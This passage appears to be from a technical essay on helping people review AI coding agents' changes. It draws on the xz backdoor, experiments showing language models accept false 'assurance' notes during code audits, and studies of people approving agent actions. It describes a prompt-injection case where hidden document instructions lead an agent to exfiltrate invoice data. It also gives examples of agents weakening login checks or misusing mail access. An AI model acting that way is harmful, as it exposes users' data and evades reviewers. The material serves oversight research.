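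Two other comparisons did use the infected library, both after Freund's disclosure. ReversingLabs, a security company, says its commercial product flagged a sudden loss of hardening functions, which protect a program against common errors and attacks. The company calls this unusual but "not explicitly malicious". If the claim is right, the useful fact was a removal, which a report that lists only additions, as Preflight's does, would have omitted.

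For *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues compiled liblzma 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 and compared the results. Their program found 79 functions that differed. A language model summarised each function and rated how sensitive its behaviour was, based on things such as whether it opened connections, read keys or changed files. A model then judged from the five highest-rated functions whether the update was malicious.

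| Model that wrote the summaries | Verdict of GPT-5 | Verdict of GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | Malicious | Benign |

These are prose summaries, but the attackers had little chance to influence them. The models worked from code that a tool had reconstructed from the compiled library, so they saw no commit messages, comments or original function names. GPT-5 described one of the new functions as "atypical for liblzma" because it wrote to a calculated memory address and then restored the old contents. It did not discover that the function could let an outsider bypass a login. GPT-5 became suspicious by comparing the function with what a compression library ought to do, and none of the five lines includes that comparison.

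The result is encouraging but weak. GPT-5 came out more than a year after the attack, and its training data may have included accounts of it. On the researchers' larger benchmark, which excludes xz, GPT-5 mini at its best setting had a precision of 98% but detected only 64% of the updates with malware. That malware was also fairly blatant, consisting of ransomware, a remote-control tool and a program for flooding servers with traffic.

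### A weakened check

The xz attackers replaced a check and then relied on privileges the program already had. Either step can cause harm without elaborate concealment, and an agent can take either by accident.

Suppose a web application shows customers their invoices, and an agent removes one line while tidying up the code:

```
 @app.get("/invoices/<number>")
-@login_required
 def show_invoice(number):
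     return invoices.load(number)
```

The call to `login_required` is gone, so anybody who guesses an invoice number can now read that invoice. The application contacts no new host, has the same permissions, and reads the same database through the same chain of calls, so the summary lists only the name of the changed file. Even a report that included removed capabilities would miss the change, because a login check is not a capability in such a report.

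This mistake happens to be easy to spot in the text diff. It would be much harder to spot if the agent had kept the line and changed a default setting in another file so that `login_required` accepted everyone.

### Misuse of access already held

Now suppose a payroll script emails each employee their payslip. An agent changes how the script looks up addresses, so each payslip now goes to the employee's whole team. The script has always had permission to read the payslips and send email, and it still uses the same mail server. Every line is again empty except the one for the changed file.

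A more detailed F that recorded each message's recipients, instead of only the mail server's address, would show the extra recipients in the delta. But every payroll run has different payslips, and staff join and leave, so the report would need a rule for what counts as an unexpected recipient. Here the rule is simply that a payslip goes only to the person it belongs to.

### Adding invariants

A rule of that kind is an invariant, a statement that should stay true in every version of a program. Adding one gives the summary a new line, designed for a particular kind of harm. For the invoice application, let U be the set of pages that a visitor can open without logging in. Then

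$$U_{\text{before}} = \{\text{/login}, \text{/help}\},$$

$$U_{\text{after}} = \{\text{/login}, \text{/help}, \text{/invoices}\},$$

$$\Delta^{+} = \{\text{/invoices}\}.$$

The change that left the other lines empty now produces a delta that a reviewer can quickly understand. But someone had to think of the property first, and each invariant has its own drawbacks.

#### Which pages require a login

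A test program can compute U by requesting every page without logging in. The project has to maintain a list of the pages meant to be public. Checking that one customer cannot open another's invoice takes more work because the test needs several accounts with realistic data.

Such a test would not have caught the xz backdoor. Freund's example used a user name that did not exist, and sshd refused the login with or without the backdoor. The attackers had made an exception for their own key, which no outside tester could have tried. Such tests are good at finding a check that has stopped working for everybody, but very poor at finding one that makes an exception for a single person.

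#### Which inputs can reach command execution

Data-flow analysis follows information through a program, for example from an uploaded file to a function that starts another program. In the invoice server, it could warn that text from an uploaded invoice now reaches `os/exec.Command`, a change that left Capslock's delta empty.

The project would first have to specify which inputs it distrusts, which functions are dangerous and which checks make an input safe. If it forgets a check, the analysis raises false alarms, and if it wrongly counts a function as a check, the analysis misses real problems. For sshd, the invariant would also have to distinguish commands run before login from those run after, because sshd is meant to run commands for logged-in users. An analysis of xz's source code would still have missed the backdoor, because the harmful code entered the library as machine code during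 the build.

A narrower invariant can be easier to check. After the disclosure, Binarly (2024) built a static check for tampering in the functions that choose between versions of a routine when a program starts, which is where the backdoor first gained control. The check can work on a compiled library without its source code, but it covers only one of the places where an attacker could interfere.

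#### Whether the release matches its source

The attack broke this invariant more clearly than any other. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, considers three ways to check it for NixOS, a Linux distribution that had shipped the malicious version.

The simplest check is to compare the release archive with the repository and reject any difference. Malka considers this impractical because maintainers often add manuals and ready-made build scripts to the archive, partly so that users don't have to install the tools that generate them. A project would have to investigate these legitimate differences or stop including these files.

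A better way is to make the archive reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it from the repository and get an identical file. PostgreSQL does this. Each project's maintainers have to do the work, and a distribution cannot impose it on the thousands of projects it packages. Malka expects adoption to be slow.

Malka therefore proposes that the distribution build xz twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and compare the finished libraries. Extra manuals would not cause a mismatch, because they do not affect the library. The method works only if identical inputs always produce identical files, which is true of xz's build but not of many other programs' builds. NixOS would have to build from the archive first, because the tools for building xz from its repository themselves depend on xz.

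The comparison also has to use builds made under the same conditions as the software users will get. According to Freund, the malicious build step inserted the backdoor only when building a Debian or RPM package. NixOS uses neither format, so two builds there might have been identical. Debian or Fedora would have been more likely to find the difference by comparing their own packages.

Even a perfect match shows only that the release came from the published source. Jia Tan's account had write access to the repository from 2022, so if every release had been required to match the repository, the attackers could have committed the altered build script there. More people would have had a chance to notice the script, but it would have been one more commit from a trusted maintainer, with a message the attackers had written.

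## How far reviewers trust a structured report

A summary of the xz update would have had several correct but empty lines. Whether such a summary helps depends on how its reader interprets an empty line. Liu and Gao studied this in language models by giving them true and false results from a program-analysis tool. Research on people is older but less direct.

### True and false notes about the same code

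Liu and Gao asked models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, using eleven model configurations from four vendors. Their analysis tool lists a function's risky operations, such as array accesses and memory copies. For each operation, it records which checks protect it on every path through the function and what remains unchecked.

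The researchers kept the code the same and varied the notes in six ways:

| Evidence | Version of the function | Notes given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | None |
| All true | Both | Everything the tool found |
| Relevant and true | Both | Notes on the operations that the repair affects |
| Irrelevant and true | Both | Notes on unprotected operations elsewhere |
| False assurance | Vulnerable | A made-up claim that the missing check exists |
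| False alarm | Repaired | A made-up claim that a check is missing or does not work |

A model could refute the false notes by reading the function. For example, one vulnerable function uses the value `pps_id` as an array index without ruling out negative numbers. According to the note's false assurance, line 12 checks for `pps_id >= 0`, but line 12 only contains `return -1;`.

Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function. Comparing false notes with no notes would not have isolated the effect of a false claim, because any note draws attention to a particular operation. The code, model and task stayed the same, so a consistent difference in verdicts must come from replacing the true claims with false ones.

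### Models accept assurances and check alarms

Giving the models all the true notes raised accuracy by two percentage points (95% interval −3 to +7) compared with giving them none. Limiting the notes to the relevant operations raised accuracy by four to six points, which was not statistically significant. The notes added little because the models could already read the checks in the code.

False notes had a larger effect, which depended on what they claimed. The table shows the four configurations that the researchers tested first.

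| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances instead of true notes, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions it had previously detected and detected only one it had previously missed. False alarms made it more accurate. Given a note that a check was missing, the model looked for the check, found it and cleared the function.

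Accuracy can hide this effect in a model that calls almost everything vulnerable, because a false alarm has little room to change its verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$\Delta_{\text{assurance}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes}),$$

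$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}.$$

They calculated the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on repaired ones. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, the asymmetry *A* would be zero.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing the first four sets of results, so they fixed a hypothesis and an analysis script before testing seven more models. In these models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24). False assurances significantly reduced detection of vulnerable functions in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

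The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. It often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to another operation. Qwen-plus disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms. False assurances did not mislead it in the first test, but they did mislead it in a later one, where its detection rate fell by 11 points.

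Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances are simply harder to refute than false alarms by asking deepseek-chat to verify each note separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, because refuting a false assurance requires establishing that a check exists nowhere on the path. Among 57 pairs tested with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

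### Remedies that failed and one that partly worked

Liu and Gao then looked for ways to make models check assurances. Printing the source line that a note cited did not help, even though the line contradicted the note. Telling the model to treat notes as unverified and to quote the code before relying on a note raised detection by 11 points, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

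Rewording each assurance as something "to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. The researchers had chosen this wording because it did best on that set, so they tested it again on 192 new pairs. Detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. The false assurances had also lowered detection less on the new pairs, so there was less to recover.

Moving the checking into a separate model call, which compared every note with the code, worked better. The auditing model then received the notes that passed and a list of those the code contradicted. In a final test on 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not significant.

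The 12-point gain probably overstates how well the separate check would work on a real report. On the same 300 pairs, false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's score by only about six points compared with true notes, so the check did more than undo the damage. Every false assurance here concerned an operation affected by the repair, so refuting it pointed the model towards the flaw. A false line in an ordinary report may concern code nowhere near the harmful part.

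All these results come from models auditing C and C++ functions in isolation, most of them no longer than 150 lines. The notes came from the researchers' own tool, and nine of the eleven configurations ran without reasoning. Nobody has repeated the experiment with reports of network connections, permissions or changed files.

### How to word an empty line

If the pattern does carry over, it matters for every delta in an effect-based summary. A new entry, such as "New outbound host: `assets.example.net`", prompts a reader to find out what the host is for. A model is most likely to accept a line like "No new network access" without checking, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking. The summary will contain that same line if an author hides a connection from the instrument.

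A report should therefore state what the instrument observed instead of what is true of the program. If the build ran once and never reached the new script, the network line might read:

```
New outbound hosts: none observed
Coverage: one build, 4 minutes; scripts/fetch.sh did not run
```

This wording is accurate even if `fetch.sh` contacts a hostile server, and it identifies the file to check. A proof can support a stronger statement, such as "the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not", as long as the line names the two policies.

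Careful wording may not be enough, because "none observed" resembles the "to verify" wording, whose effect failed to replicate. Caper's reports already include a coverage statement, yet the weaker approver in Wu and colleagues' tests prevented no more harm with the report than without it. Leaving out empty lines also has a drawback, since deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by ten points when Liu and Gao removed the assurances from true, relevant notes.

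Separate verification is the more promising approach. Before the reviewer reads the report, another program could compare each empty line with its coverage. If a changed file never ran, the program would mark "no new network access" as unsupported and give the reason. Deleting the line would probably work less well. In an earlier comparison by Liu and Gao, withholding refuted notes raised detection by 6 points, while showing them as contradicted raised it by 13. The program would need the traces and the changed files, because nobody can refute "no new network access" from the report alone.

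### People and Android's permission lists

Long before coding agents, Android gave millions of people a structured list to review. Before installing an app, they saw the permissions it requested, such as sending text messages or reading contacts. The app's description could not change this list, and Android blocked the app from using any permission not on it.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 more. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

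The questions were fairly strict, and some tested whether a person knew that permission to read a calendar does not include permission to edit it. About a fifth of the laboratory participants were aware of permissions and understood them reasonably well, and the same proportion could describe a time when the list had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews. But an agent's change to a private project may have only one reviewer, who may not be in that minority.

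The list also had a gap that the researchers missed at first. They wrote a quiz question assuming that an app with only the camera permission could not open the user's photo library, but later discovered that every app could view and edit the library without any permission. A careful user who found no line about photos would have wrongly concluded that the app could not access them.

Android's list was harder to use than a list of changes would be. It contained every permission an app requested, including ones that many harmless apps also requested, and a user updating a familiar app would care mainly about what was new. The study shows that people may ignore an accurate structured list, but it doesn't show how they would treat a short list of changes.

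### Why a 93% approval rate is hard to interpret

Coding agents usually ask for permission one action at a time. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and gave a figure of 97% in its August 2026 announcement. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a reviewer who judged every request correctly would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved refusal.

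The company's experiment with planted commands is better evidence of inattention, since testers refused only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous ones. Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code proposed before starting work. People may read a single proposal for a whole task more closely than a long series of prompts, which would favour one report per task. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

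Many developers say they do not read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. Of those, 47.7% reported reading the requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them, and 20.6% approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Respondents' answers also suggest which lines of a report people would skip. 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain privileges. But 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, which it can obtain by reading a file. A report should therefore name any credential file the agent read, because a reviewer might regard "one file read" as harmless.

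Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that may be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

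In a survey of volunteers who described their own habits, developers who inspected text diffs were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and reads of secret files. The survey cannot show whether reading diffs encourages careful approval or careful people are more likely to read diffs.

### Experiments with better displays

A clearer display can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, with twelve participants in each. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the original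 display that the agent was right.

One participant in the first study asked the agent to order food. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. A line giving the cart's final contents would have exposed the mistake. Participants often accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is another argument for reporting the end state.

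*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a separate experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent also showed misplaced confidence. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change, so they missed defects that produced no visible error.

Asking people to decide in advance which consequences they would accept has not solved the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people supervising a simulated day of agent actions. Salerno and colleagues report that participants' rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Most people had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved the harmful actions when the agent asked.

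*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of an effect-based summary on people. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

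The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. One display also stated the action's combined consequence, in this case that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor. A monitor supplied the facts from recorded events, not from the agent's account.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
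|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the consequence display, but this difference could be chance (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When a violation depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

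These reviewers were probably more alert than usual, because half the requests were unsafe. They also had only twelve decisions to make. At 33 seconds each, 200 decisions would take almost two hours, and few people would stay this careful throughout an agent session that long.

Hossain and colleagues tested approval of a single action before it happens. Nobody appears to have published a study in which people review a finished agent task from an effect-based summary, or one that compares such a summary with the agent's prose. How people respond to a line that is wrongly left empty is also untested. Participants in the Hossain study saw correct consequence statements, but in a separate evaluation the monitor behind the display missed 13 of 120 violations. In those cases, a reviewer would have had no warning and might have taken its absence as a reason to approve.
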